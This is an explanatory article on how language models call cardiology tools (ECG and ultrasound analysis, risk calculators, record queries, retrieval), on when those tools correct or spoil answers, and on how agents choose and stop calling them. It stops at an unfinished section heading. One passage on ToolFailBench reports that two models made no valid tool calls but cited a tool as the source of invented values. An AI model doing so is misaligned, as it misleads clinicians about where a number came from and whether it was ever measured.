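# When cardiology tools and retrieval improve language models' clinical answers, and when they add errors

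## What it means for a language model to use a cardiology tool

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes answers to requests. Some models also accept images. Developers of medical software now connect these models to other programs, called tools, which the models can use while answering a question. A cardiology tool may measure an electrocardiogram, analyse an ultrasound recording of the heart, compute a risk score, look something up in the patient's record, or search guidelines and journals. A tool's output can correct an answer the model would have got wrong, but it can also lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a fair evaluation of any tool has to count both effects.

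### One tool call, from request to answer

In an invented example, a 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department after two hours of chest pain. His record contains a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. It also lists four medicines: metoprolol, atorvastatin, citalopram for depression, and clarithromycin, an antibiotic he started three days ago. The doctor asks a language model whether anything on the ECG is relevant to these medicines.

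The model cannot run a measurement program itself and can only write a request for one. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations are available and what inputs they take, the model writes a structured request, and the surrounding software runs the operation and returns the result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that each request contains the tool's name, the input, and an identifier that later matches the result to the call. For the man with chest pain, the name might be "measure_ecg" and the input the archive number of his recording.

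The hospital's software fetches the recording, runs the measurement program and gets back five measurements: heart rate 75 beats per minute, PR interval 168 ms, QRS duration 96 ms, QT interval 440 ms and corrected QT interval 492 ms. It adds these to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words. OpenAI's *function calling* describes the same exchange, in which the software sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output together. The context now holds the doctor's question, the medication list and the five measurements, but not the ECG trace. It also lacks the measurement program's code, because the model receives only the tool's description and result. If the program put the end of a wave in the wrong place, nothing in the context would show the error.

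The model can now tell the doctor that 492 milliseconds is long for a man, that citalopram and clarithromycin can each lengthen this interval, and that a long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The model learned all of this in training except the number, which came from the tool. None of the tool's five numbers describes the part of the trace that changes in many heart attacks, so reassuring the doctor about the chest pain would go beyond what the tool measured.

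Copying a tool's result into the answer can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. *ECG-Agent* (Chung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers successive questions about an ECG. Another language model checked the system's faithfulness, meaning whether each answer agreed with the tool output just before it. For full hospital ECGs, 85% to 89% of answers agreed, depending on the size of the model. For the single-channel recordings typical of watches and patches, 91% to 94% agreed.

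One call often leads to another. The model might next look up the man's troponin, a blood marker of damage to heart muscle, and pass it to a calculator for the HEART score, which combines the history, the ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A model that works this way, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last, is called an agent. In Anthropic's description of the loop, the software sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool calls the model returns, appends the results and sends everything again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the loop stops for another reason, such as a length limit. A failed call is fairly easy to handle because the software can mark the result as an error. Chung and colleagues trained their system to take a separate "response fail" action when a tool returned empty values. These methods don't catch a number that is plausible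 but wrong, because the call appears to have succeeded.

### What the ECG and the echocardiogram record

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads, each of which shows the same electrical activity from a different angle. On a typical lead, a normal beat appears as a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a broader T wave as the lower chambers recover. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so clinicians correct it for heart rate, often by dividing it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats per minute that time is 0.8 seconds, so the QT interval of 440 milliseconds in the example is divided by √0.8 to give 492 milliseconds.

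The ST segment is the part of an ECG between the QRS complex and the T wave. When it rises above the baseline in neighbouring leads, a coronary artery may be blocked. In *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence*, Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues (2026) list the main things clinicians look for on an ECG: abnormal rhythms, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and faults in the conduction of the electrical signal. Some of these require a measurement in milliseconds, and others require a label, such as atrial fibrillation. Different programs usually produce the measurements and the labels.

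An ECG shows the heart's electrical activity but gives little information about how well the heart pumps. Clinicians assess pumping with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound recording of the moving heart. The operator holds a probe against the chest in several standard positions, each giving a different view of the chambers, walls and valves. Doppler measurements add the speed and direction of blood flow.

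The ejection fraction is the number doctors quote most often from an echocardiogram. It is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. If the ventricle holds 120 millilitres when full and 50 after it contracts, the ejection fraction is (120 − 50) / 120, or 58%. Guidelines class heart failure with an ejection fraction of 40% or less as "reduced", and that class has its own set of drugs. Near that threshold, a six-millilitre difference in tracing the wall of the ventricle can move a patient from one class to another. If the same ventricle holds 72 millilitres after it contracts, the ejection fraction is 40%, and if it holds 66, the ejection fraction is 45%.

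### Five kinds of tool

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Signal analysis | The voltages of an ECG | Heart rate, intervals, labels for rhythm or disease |
| Image analysis | Ultrasound recordings, X-rays, scans | Ejection fraction, chamber sizes, outlines, written findings |
| Calculators | Age, blood pressure, laboratory values and similar | A risk score or another computed value |
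| Record queries | A patient identifier and a query | Test results, medicines, past diagnoses |
| Retrieval | A search phrase | Passages from guidelines, textbooks or journals |

Signal and image tools turn waveforms and images into findings that a language model can use. According to Khan and colleagues, most medical language models learn from journals, textbooks and health records, so they serve as stores of knowledge rather than readers of waveforms. They add that models accepting several kinds of input usually still trail specialised ECG models, because formats suited to text and pictures are poorly suited to a rapid series of voltages. Older results show that performance also depends heavily on the form of the input. In the studies up to April 2024 that Gendler (2026) reviewed in *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, GPT-4 interpreted 36 of 40 ECG vignettes correctly, compared with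 31 for emergency physicians, but did worse on questions about echocardiography. A written vignette already describes the findings that a signal tool would have to extract from the waveform.

Calculators supply exact arithmetic. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that looks up the medical formula it needs and then has a code interpreter do the calculation instead of the language model. Record queries supply facts about one patient, which no training text could contain. Retrieval supplies text that is newer or more specific than what the model learned. Search software ranks stored passages by their relevance to the question and adds the best matches to the context.

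The division between model and tool is less clear than the table suggests, because some tools contain language models. *HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system whose waveform tool is a conventional signal-processing library that returns structured numbers. Its image tools, however, are a small language model that accepts pictures. Its risk calculator, which covers twenty scores, uses a language model to extract the inputs from clinical notes before fixed rules compute the score. If the model extracts last year's blood pressure, the score can be wrong even though the arithmetic is exact.

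### Counting corrections and reversals

Suppose a base model, meaning the language model without its tools, answers a share *a* of questions correctly. Give it a tool and put the same questions again. Let *c*, the correction rate, be the share of its wrong answers that become right. Let *d*, the reversal rate, be the share of its right answers that become wrong. The right answers that survive make up *a*(1 − *d*) of all questions, and the corrected ones add (1 − *a*)*c*. Subtracting the original accuracy *a* leaves the change:

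change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*

Suppose a tool corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers (*c* = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its right ones (*d* = 0.05). A model that starts at 60% accuracy has 400 wrong answers in every 1,000. The tool corrects 120 of them and spoils 30 of the 600 right ones, so accuracy rises by 9 percentage points. A model that starts at 90% has only 100 wrong answers. The tool corrects 30 of them but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Corrections and new errors balance when the starting accuracy *a* equals *c*/(*c* + *d*), which is about 86% here.

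Reitich (2026) derives the same equation in *Correction and Corruption* and stresses that it is an accounting identity, true of any set of questions scored before and after the tool is used. He also expresses the break-even point as a ratio of the two rates. For the tool to help, the correction rate must be more than three times the reversal rate at a starting accuracy of 75%, and more than nineteen times at 95%. As base models improve, a tool that once helped can therefore start to lower accuracy even if the tool stays the same, unless its reversal rate also falls.

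How often a tool corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones both depend on the model using it. The clearest example comes from arithmetic. Reitich had a model solve 500 problems, then solve them again with another model's worked solutions. Solutions from a Mistral model corrected 32 of Llama 3.2's 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Llama 3.2's solutions corrected 263 of the Mistral model's 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Clinical tests also show this dependence on the model, though less starkly. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), six models answered the same 100 test items with and without tools. Tools cut the share of wrong responses by 6 to 30 percentage points for five of the models and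 by only 3 for GPT-5.4.

Correction and reversal rates also depend on the cases. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management*, tested a tool that outlines the relevant region of a medical image. None of the image sets discussed here is specific to cardiology, but the experiment is one of the few that report both corrections and reversals. On 1,166 chest X-ray questions, the model started at 60.6% correct. With the outlines, it corrected 8.7% of all answers and changed 5.7% from right to wrong. That is a correction rate of *c* = 0.22 among initially wrong answers and a reversal rate of *d* = 0.09 among initially right ones. On 200 questions about bowel polyps, the model started at 72.5%, with *c* = 0.44 and *d* = 0.10. The correction rate was therefore twice as high as on the X-rays, while the reversal rate was nearly the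 same. Even when better reference outlines replaced the tool's own, the model still changed 5.7% of the X-ray answers from right to wrong.

### Accuracy, top-3 accuracy and paired comparison

Accuracy, the share of questions with a correct final answer, is the usual measure. Ren and colleagues call it reliable but coarse, because it doesn't measure how the model reached its answer. It also counts missing a heart attack and misnaming a harmless extra heartbeat as equal errors. Accuracy depends on the mix of cases too. In the polyp set, a program that always answered "neoplastic" would score 72.0%, half a percentage point below the model without its tool.

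Diagnosis studies often report top-3 accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues define as whether the correct diagnosis appears among the system's three most confident predictions. They seem to have calculated their scores differently. They report 0.556 on 30 cases, which would be 16.7 cases under that definition. But their experts listed three diagnoses for each patient, or 90 in total, and 50 out of 90 rounds to 0.556. Their score of 0.597 on 100 cases likewise fits 179 out of 300. The scores are therefore probably the share of listed diagnoses that the system found, in which case 0.597 does not mean that it missed the diagnosis in four patients out of ten. Readers comparing top-3 scores across studies have to check which measure each study uses.

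Neither measure isolates the effect of a tool unless the same model answers the same cases with and without it. Chung and colleagues compared their ECG system with other models that had no tools, so their results show which system answers better but can't be used to calculate *c* or *d*. Even a proper before-and-after test isn't enough to calculate these two rates if it reports only totals. Reitich works through a published experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and fell from 191 correct to 183. Those totals fit a review that spoiled eight right answers and corrected none, but also one that spoiled seventeen and corrected all nine wrong ones.

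An average gain can hide losses in the same way. Huang and colleagues' outlining tool raised mean accuracy across four sets of images from 77.4% to 79.2%, but the whole gain came from the X-ray and polyp sets. On the other two, where the model already scored above 80%, accuracy fell by 0.4 and 0.3 points. These losses are tiny, but they occurred where the formula would predict them.

Some reversals happen without the tool, because a model can give different answers when it tries the same question twice. Huang and colleagues measured this by having the model choose between two of its own answers, both produced without the tool. This reversed 6.0% of answers on the polyp questions, compared with 7.0% with the tool, a difference of two questions in 200. It corrected 6.5%, compared with 12.0% with the tool. Most of the polyp reversals may come from the model's instability rather than a misleading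 outline, but without this control they would all have seemed to come from the tool.

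## Deciding whether to call a tool, and which one

A tool can correct an answer only if the model calls it. The model has to identify a missing fact, choose a tool that can supply it, fill in the tool's inputs, and then determine when it has enough information to answer, and it can go wrong at every step. Suppose the doctor treating the 67-year-old man with chest pain now asks whether the patient is having a heart attack. The model has his ECG intervals and can also look up blood tests, fetch other recordings and search guidelines.

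| Decision | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is a fact missing? | Missed call | The model answers from the ECG intervals and never looks up troponin |
| Is a fact missing? | Needless call | It searches the guidelines for the normal range of heart rate, which it already knows |
| Which tool? | Wrong tool | It measures the intervals again, although the question turns on the ST segment |
| Which inputs? | Wrong input | It fetches the ECG from a visit two years ago |
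| Is this enough? | Stopping too early | It answers after one normal troponin, although a second sample some hours later could show a rise |

A missed call leaves a wrong answer uncorrected, which lowers the correction rate. A needless call can make a correct answer wrong. A call with the wrong input is harder to spot than either of these errors because it still appears to succeed.

### Recognising that a fact is missing

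Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks, a fifth of them medical. In 750 tasks the model needed a tool, which Soni set to return a value different from the one the model would probably remember. Each model failed to call a tool on between 12% and 29% of these tasks. In the other 250, the model had the same tools but could answer directly. Seventeen models called a tool on under 2% of these, but Llama 3.1 70B did so on 78% and Llama 3.1 8B on 98%. Qwen2.5 72B, which is about as large as the bigger Llama, made no needless calls, so size alone doesn't explain them.

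Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid tool calls, but some of their answers named a tool as the source of invented values. A doctor reading such an answer would have to check the log of tool calls to find out that no tool had run.

Soni's prompts specified when to call a tool, and the same tasks counted as needing one for every model. But whether a model needs a tool depends on what it can do without one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then offered four small models a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for factual questions. The models chose wrongly whether to call the tool on 27% to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of factual questions.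 On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38% of problems and missed necessary calls on 3.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B made needless calls on 15% and missed necessary ones on 39%. Some of the missed calls would have made little difference, because a model that answers correctly nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool.

Larger models have the same difficulty. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested GPT-5.5 and other models on describing people, things and other subjects taken from real chat logs, with web search available. On a factual accuracy scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Taking the better of the searched and unsearched answers for every question would have given 0.94. That ideal policy would have searched on 39% of questions. GPT-5.5 searched on 32%,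 which was nearly often enough, but on the wrong questions. Some of the gap to 0.94 is probably luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary between attempts and the ideal policy always keeps the better one.

Wu and colleagues also report figures for GPT-OSS-120B that resemble the correction and reversal rates. Search improved 154 of the 350 answers (44%) that were weak or middling without it, and worsened 48 of the 150 (32%) that were already good. If every improvement turned a wrong answer right and every worsening turned a right answer wrong, a model with these rates would become less accurate by always searching once it could answer more than about 58% of questions correctly on its own.

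Models seem to carry some usable information about their own limits. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on each open model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to predict whether the model needed help. For most models, this predicted need better than asking the model directly. With the classifier, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same task rose from 0.72 to 0.76, matching its score when it searched every time, but with searches on only 72% of questions. Predicting whether the tool would help was much harder, because that depends on what the tool will return. Cheng and colleagues could also predict the need for a tool from the activations, at least on arithmetic, and found that most wrong choices arose in turning that signal into an action. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports the same gap between signal and action.

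The clinical evidence is thinner. In *CP-Env*, a simulated hospital, GPT-5 had the highest diagnostic accuracy and hardly used its optional tools, while models with middling accuracy, such as Llama-4-Scout and GLM-4.5-Air, used them most. According to *CP-Env* (2025), the models often misjudged when they needed help. But those tools were PubMed, Wikipedia and a consultation between specialists, which all supply general knowledge or opinion. A model that knows enough cardiology can skip a textbook search, but it still has to look up a patient's troponin. Agents do request missing facts about the patient, at least at the start. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), every model tested consulted the patient record in at least 89% of cases and the physical examination in at least 92%. The models were more selective about requesting the tool that supplied ECG and endoscopy results.

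### Choosing the tool and filling in its inputs

Many agents use a reason-and-act loop, often called ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 107 tasks built around scans, pathology slides and reports. Each task came with a clinician-checked sequence of two to four tool steps. None of the five tools was specific to cardiology.

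GPT-5.4 scored 60.7% when it looked at the images and answered without tools, but 31.5% when it chose its own tools. When it was told the correct next tool at every step and wrote only the inputs and the answer, it scored 49.5%. Better tool choice recovered 18 of the 29 points lost. The other 11 must have other causes, such as bad inputs, misuse of the results or the difficulty of working in a multi-step loop. Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from being told the right tool, rising from 31.3% to 66.4%.

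Ashraf and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have the medical ability but can't manage the tools. That is plausible, though much of the trouble was formatting. The models made errors in following the required protocol in 64% of runs, and these were the first error in 58% of the failures. Choosing the wrong tool came first in 42%. Software better fitted to a particular model might avoid many of the protocol errors. They also found that 99% of runs used fewer tools than the clinicians' sequence, but that figure includes any run in which the model answered correctly with fewer tools.

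Bad inputs can also waste calls. *MedAI* (2025) describes an agent for questions about drug treatment that repeated calls because it got the names of the input fields wrong. The agent also picked unsuitable tools when a search had already offered better ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) points out that a malformed query to a patient record may return an empty result with no error message. This can be worse than a repeated call.

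When two tools could do the same job, even a model that writes perfect requests has little basis for choosing between them. Tool descriptions cover what each tool is for but rarely how well it works on a given kind of case. *EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a memory of past cases. Its agent works on chest X-rays with six tools, including a disease classifier, a report writer and a program that locates findings on the image. After each case, the same language model scores every tool call from −1 to 1, based on whether the output was relevant, added something new, helped to separate the possible diagnoses, appeared correctly in the reasoning, and agreed with the final answer. It is not given the correct answer. For a new case, the software finds up to three earlier questions with nearly identical clinical tags and adds their tool calls, inputs and scores to the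 model's context.

On 2,500 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5 scored 82.4% alone, 83.1% with the tools, and 85.7% with the tools and the memory of how they had performed before. The open model Qwen3-VL 32B scored 63.1%, 64.0% and 65.2%. For both models, adding the memory raised the score more than adding the tools had. Only a third of the questions had a match in Qwen's memory, so its overall gain of 1.2 points from the memory could mean a gain of about 3.6 points on those questions.

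The gain is less consistent than it looks from those averages. When Li and colleagues divided the questions into five parts and tested Qwen on each part with a memory built from the other four, accuracy rose in three parts and fell by 1.6 points in each of the other two. On a separate set of 114 X-ray questions, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.7%, a gain of nine questions.

The scoring method also looks risky, because a tool earns credit for agreeing with the final answer even when that answer is wrong. Li and colleagues checked this by scoring the calls against the correct answers instead, and accuracy hardly changed (65.1%). With the memory, the agent called the report writer 1.78 times per case, down from 2.06. In one example, the agent without the memory sent the same image twice for a question that required a front and a side view, but with the memory it sent both views. Li and colleagues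 call such examples anecdotal and don't claim that inputs improved in general. None of the studies discussed here tried this kind of memory on ECG or ultrasound tools.

### Stopping too early

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of when agents stop gathering information. It tests 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases written for the study. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final stage in which genetic and molecular results become available. At every turn, the model either requests one piece of information or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. A second language model matches each request to the items on file. Five copies of that second model grade the answers by majority vote, and their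 grades agreed well with a haematologist's.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models made 7.5 requests per case in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, although that round contained the molecular results that treatment depends on. About 59% of requests produced information, 17% were invalid, 15% were for something not yet available, and the rest led to a hint about a similar item.

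Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69 across the 32 models. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Their data support the claim about seeking information better than the claim about knowledge, because stronger models may both request more information and have more medical knowledge. The study also did not test the same models with the complete file from the start, which would have shown how many errors remain when no information is missing.

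The study also followed diagnoses from the first round to the last. Of 323 that were wrong or only partly right at the start, 111 were right by the end. Of 307 that were right at the start, 156 no longer were. That reversal rate looks higher because the standard became stricter between rounds. A model could earn full marks early on for naming the disease, but later had to name its molecular subtype as well. Most of the 156 ended as partly right. The paper describes wrong diagnoses as persisting at nearly twice the rate of right ones, but its counts put the rates at 66% and 49%. Recovery varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

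Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because the reasoning was mostly sound as far as it went. On a scale that clinicians use to grade written reasoning, 91% of the traces scored as high quality. A reviewing model found a specific reasoning error in only 9% of them, most often ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. The count of requests shows how much the reasoning left out.

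More tool calls don't necessarily improve an agent's answers. In *CAREAgent* (2026), a system that generates clinical orders, runs with two or three tool calls did best on two sets of cases. Runs with none or one did slightly worse, and runs with four to nine did much worse. The paper attributes the decline to redundant and noisy information. But hard cases could produce the same pattern, since an agent tends to make more calls when it has trouble with a case. Running the same cases at several call counts, each fixed in advance, would separate the two explanations.

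### How CardAIc-Agents makes these decisions

Few cardiology systems handle the whole sequence from plan to final answer. *CardAIc-Agents* (Zhang, Bunting and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does, dividing the decisions between a planner and a language model called the "chief cardiologist". The planner searches heart-related text from hospital websites, Britain's National Health Service, the MedlinePlus health site and recent guidelines, and writes an ordered plan from the passages it finds. The chief cardiologist judges whether the case is complex, carries out the plan by calling tools, and gives the final answer. In complex cases, the planner runs again after every step to summarise the results so far and decide whether to continue, and it may rewrite the next step. An abnormal ECG can therefore lead to an ultrasound analysis that the original plan did not include.

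The tools cover most of the kinds described earlier:

- One program turns laboratory results into text, and another removes noise from the ECG.
- NeuroKit2, a signal-processing library, measures the ECG's intervals.
- Two ultrasound programs identify the view and outline the heart's structures.
- A "cardiology fellow", which is a model fine-tuned (trained further) for the purpose, suggests a diagnosis from the laboratory results, the ECG and the ultrasound together.
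- A discussion tool has two general models, MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL, examine the case separately. The chief merges their opinions, and the two then review the merged version alongside the other tools' results. This continues until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.

Two cardiologists checked some of the intermediate results. In ten sampled cases, the program that identifies ultrasound views got all the key views right, and more than 80% of the others. The cardiologists rated ECG wave detection as suboptimal, mainly because they required it to find every heartbeat precisely.

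Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of patient data. For heart failure, they used 1,524 patients from MIMIC-IV, with laboratory results, ECGs and ultrasound, and 268 cases from PTB Diagnostic, with only ECGs and basic patient information. For heart attacks, they used 10,147 patients from PTB-XL, also with only ECGs and basic patient information. The table gives accuracy, then the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen patient with the disease as more likely to have it than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

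| System | MIMIC-IV | PTB-XL | PTB Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, direct answer | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.88 |
| MedGemma, step-by-step reasoning | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.75 |
| MedGemma, reason-and-act loop with tools | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.80 |
| Janus-Pro, fine-tuned | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
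| CardAIc-Agents | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.88 |

### Whether tools made MedGemma worse

MedGemma is Google's medical model for text and images, and its three results come closest to testing how tools affect a single base model in cardiology. With tools in a reason-and-act loop, its accuracy rose by 27 points on PTB-XL but fell by 9 on MIMIC-IV and by 7 on PTB Diagnostic. At face value, these results suggest that tools helped with heart attacks and did harm with heart failure.

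The middle row complicates this, because asking MedGemma to reason step by step without tools lowered its accuracy on all three sets, by 11 points on MIMIC-IV and 18 on PTB Diagnostic. A reason-and-act loop also makes the model write out its reasoning, so the step-by-step version is arguably the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, tools raised accuracy on all three sets, by 30 points on PTB-XL, 11 on PTB Diagnostic and 2 on MIMIC-IV, though the 2-point gain is well within the margin of error. If this is the right comparison, the reasoning lowered accuracy and the tools recovered part of the loss.

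The AUC supports that view only in part. On MIMIC-IV, it stayed almost unchanged at 0.81 with step-by-step reasoning and fell to 0.71 only when tools were added. So the reasoning seems mainly to have shifted MedGemma's threshold for answering "yes", while the loop with tools made it worse at telling sicker patients from healthier ones. One possible explanation for the drop is that agents tend to give coarsely rounded probabilities, which lower the AUC. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their own system has a lower AUC than Janus-Pro.

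They attribute the drop on MIMIC-IV to its longer, more complex text, which may have led MedGemma to make redundant or useless calls. That doesn't explain why accuracy also fell below that of a direct answer on PTB Diagnostic, which has no long laboratory record. Accuracy on PTB Diagnostic is also a weak guide. LLaVA-Med, another medical model in the comparison, scored 0.12 there. If the task was a yes-or-no question, reversing all of its answers would have scored 0.88, well above every system in the table. This suggests that nearly all the cases had the same correct answer.

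The gain on PTB-XL is much more certain. MedGemma alone was barely better than guessing on either measure, and with tools it reached 0.83 on both. A cleaner experiment on the other two sets would keep the reason-and-act loop but disable the tools, then count corrections and reversals patient by patient. The base model may also matter. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), weaker models seemed to gain less from tools, and some did worse with them.

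### Which parts of the system account for its accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations on MIMIC-IV, removing parts of CardAIc-Agents one at a time. The complete system scored 0.87. It scored 0.84 without the discussion tool, 0.80 without the stepwise updates, and 0.77 without the planner and its retrieved text. The last figure doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the same part of the system finds the passages and writes the plan. A plan written from the model's own knowledge might have kept much of the benefit.

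Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when the planner received three passages and declined with more. The discussion tool worked best with two rounds, and every other number they tried did worse than no discussion at all, which makes the tool's benefit fragile. They chose both settings on MIMIC-IV, the data set that also supplied the ablation results. If they used the same patients for both purposes, the three points credited to discussion come partly from picking the best setting after the fact.

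The largest gap in the evidence concerns the "cardiology fellow", which proposes an answer to the same question the system is scored on. All three ablations keep this component, and the results don't include a score for the fellow alone. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.87 comes from planning and choosing tools, and how much from passing on the fellow's diagnosis.

The fine-tuned single models suggest what such a tool could do on its own. Janus-Pro, which makes no plan and calls no tools, matched the whole system on PTB-XL and came within three points on MIMIC-IV and two on PTB Diagnostic. Its AUC was higher on PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV. It scored 0.84 on MIMIC-IV, the same as CardAIc-Agents without the discussion tool. If the fellow is about as good as Janus-Pro, the versions that scored 0.77 and 0.80 would have done better by repeating the fellow's diagnosis, and the chief must have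 overruled the fellow in some cases where it was right. The later conference version, *CardAIc-Agents* (Zhang, Bunting and colleagues, 2026), claims an advantage over general models and other agents in its abstract, which no longer mentions fine-tuned models. Scoring the fellow alone on the same patients would show how much the other tools and the planning add.

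## Tools that read electrocardiograms

A language model can receive an ECG in three ways. It can look at an image of the tracing. It can receive the voltages after another network has converted them into a form it can process alongside the words of the question, and models built this way are called ECG language models. Or a separate program can analyse the voltages and send the model only the results, such as a heart rate of 75 or the label "atrial fibrillation". Only the separate program is a tool in the sense used so far, but models that read ECGs without one are also relevant here because a tool would have to correct their mistakes.

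### General models reading ECG pictures

In one comparison, language models that read ECGs directly appeared to do fairly well. *How well do large language models interpret ECGs?* (Kamalanathan, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 70 tracings from a series of ECG textbooks. Two reviewers scored each answer against the book's diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 7. Gemini averaged 6.09, GPT-4o 6.04 and Claude 5.41, and the differences could be due to chance. All three did poorly on the heart's electrical axis, the overall direction in which the signal spreads, and on bundle branch block, a delay in one of the heart's main conducting pathways. But textbook authors choose ECGs for their clarity, and the models may have trained on some of these tracings.

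Results were much worse on tracings from an ordinary ward. In *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026) also used 70 ECGs, taken from consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen. They erased the machine's printed measurements and asked six general models nine questions about each tracing. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 78.3% of its answers right, slightly below the 79% it would have scored by giving the most common answer to every question.

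Most of the findings were absent from most of the ECGs, so a model could do well by always answering "no", and several nearly did. Four of the six models missed all nine cases of atrial fibrillation, and the other two found one each. For a long corrected QT interval (QTc), the best model found 10 of 22 cases and two models found none. Gemini 2.5 found the most ECGs with significant ST changes, 3 of 14, but it also raised 13 false alarms.

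Newer models had similar trouble. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, showed 13 ECGs five times each to five models, including ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models got 52% to 65% of the categorical questions right, while always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 76%. The best model's heart rate estimates were off by an average of 15 beats a minute, and the worst model's by 47. Thirteen ECGs are too few to rank the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 was both the most consistent across repeats and the least accurate, so getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it's right.

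In the largest of these tests with detailed results, the models only had to classify ECGs as normal or abnormal. *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki, 2026) used 1,488 images, about half of them abnormal. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.53, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On images with the usual background grid, GPT-5.2 flagged 83% of the abnormal ECGs, but only half of the ECGs it flagged were abnormal, the same as if it had flagged them at random.

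Ahammad and colleagues also trained four image classifiers, which reached 0.92 to 0.94 on the same pictures. This shows that the pictures contained enough information for the task. The comparison was uneven, though, because the classifiers had learned from nearly 12,000 ECGs in the same collection, while the language models got no examples. The language models also had to reply with only a label and a confidence score, which left no room for a written lead-by-lead analysis.

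ChatGPT 5.2 did better on the narrower question of whether a patient had a blocked coronary artery. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026) used 36 ECGs from patients sent for emergency coronary imaging, 24 of whom had a blocked artery. ChatGPT found 13 of the 24, with one false alarm among the other 12 patients. Five emergency specialists, deciding by majority vote, found 16, also with one false alarm. Gemini 3 Pro found 14 but raised six false alarms, and its stated confidence averaged 94% when it was right and 93% when it was wrong. These ECGs were already public, so here too the models may have trained on them.

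*Multimodal large language models demonstrate consistently low accuracy for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), presented at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August, bases that conclusion on a benchmark of 599 cases. The other tests cover models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and later models may read tracings better.

### Right answers that don't come from the tracing

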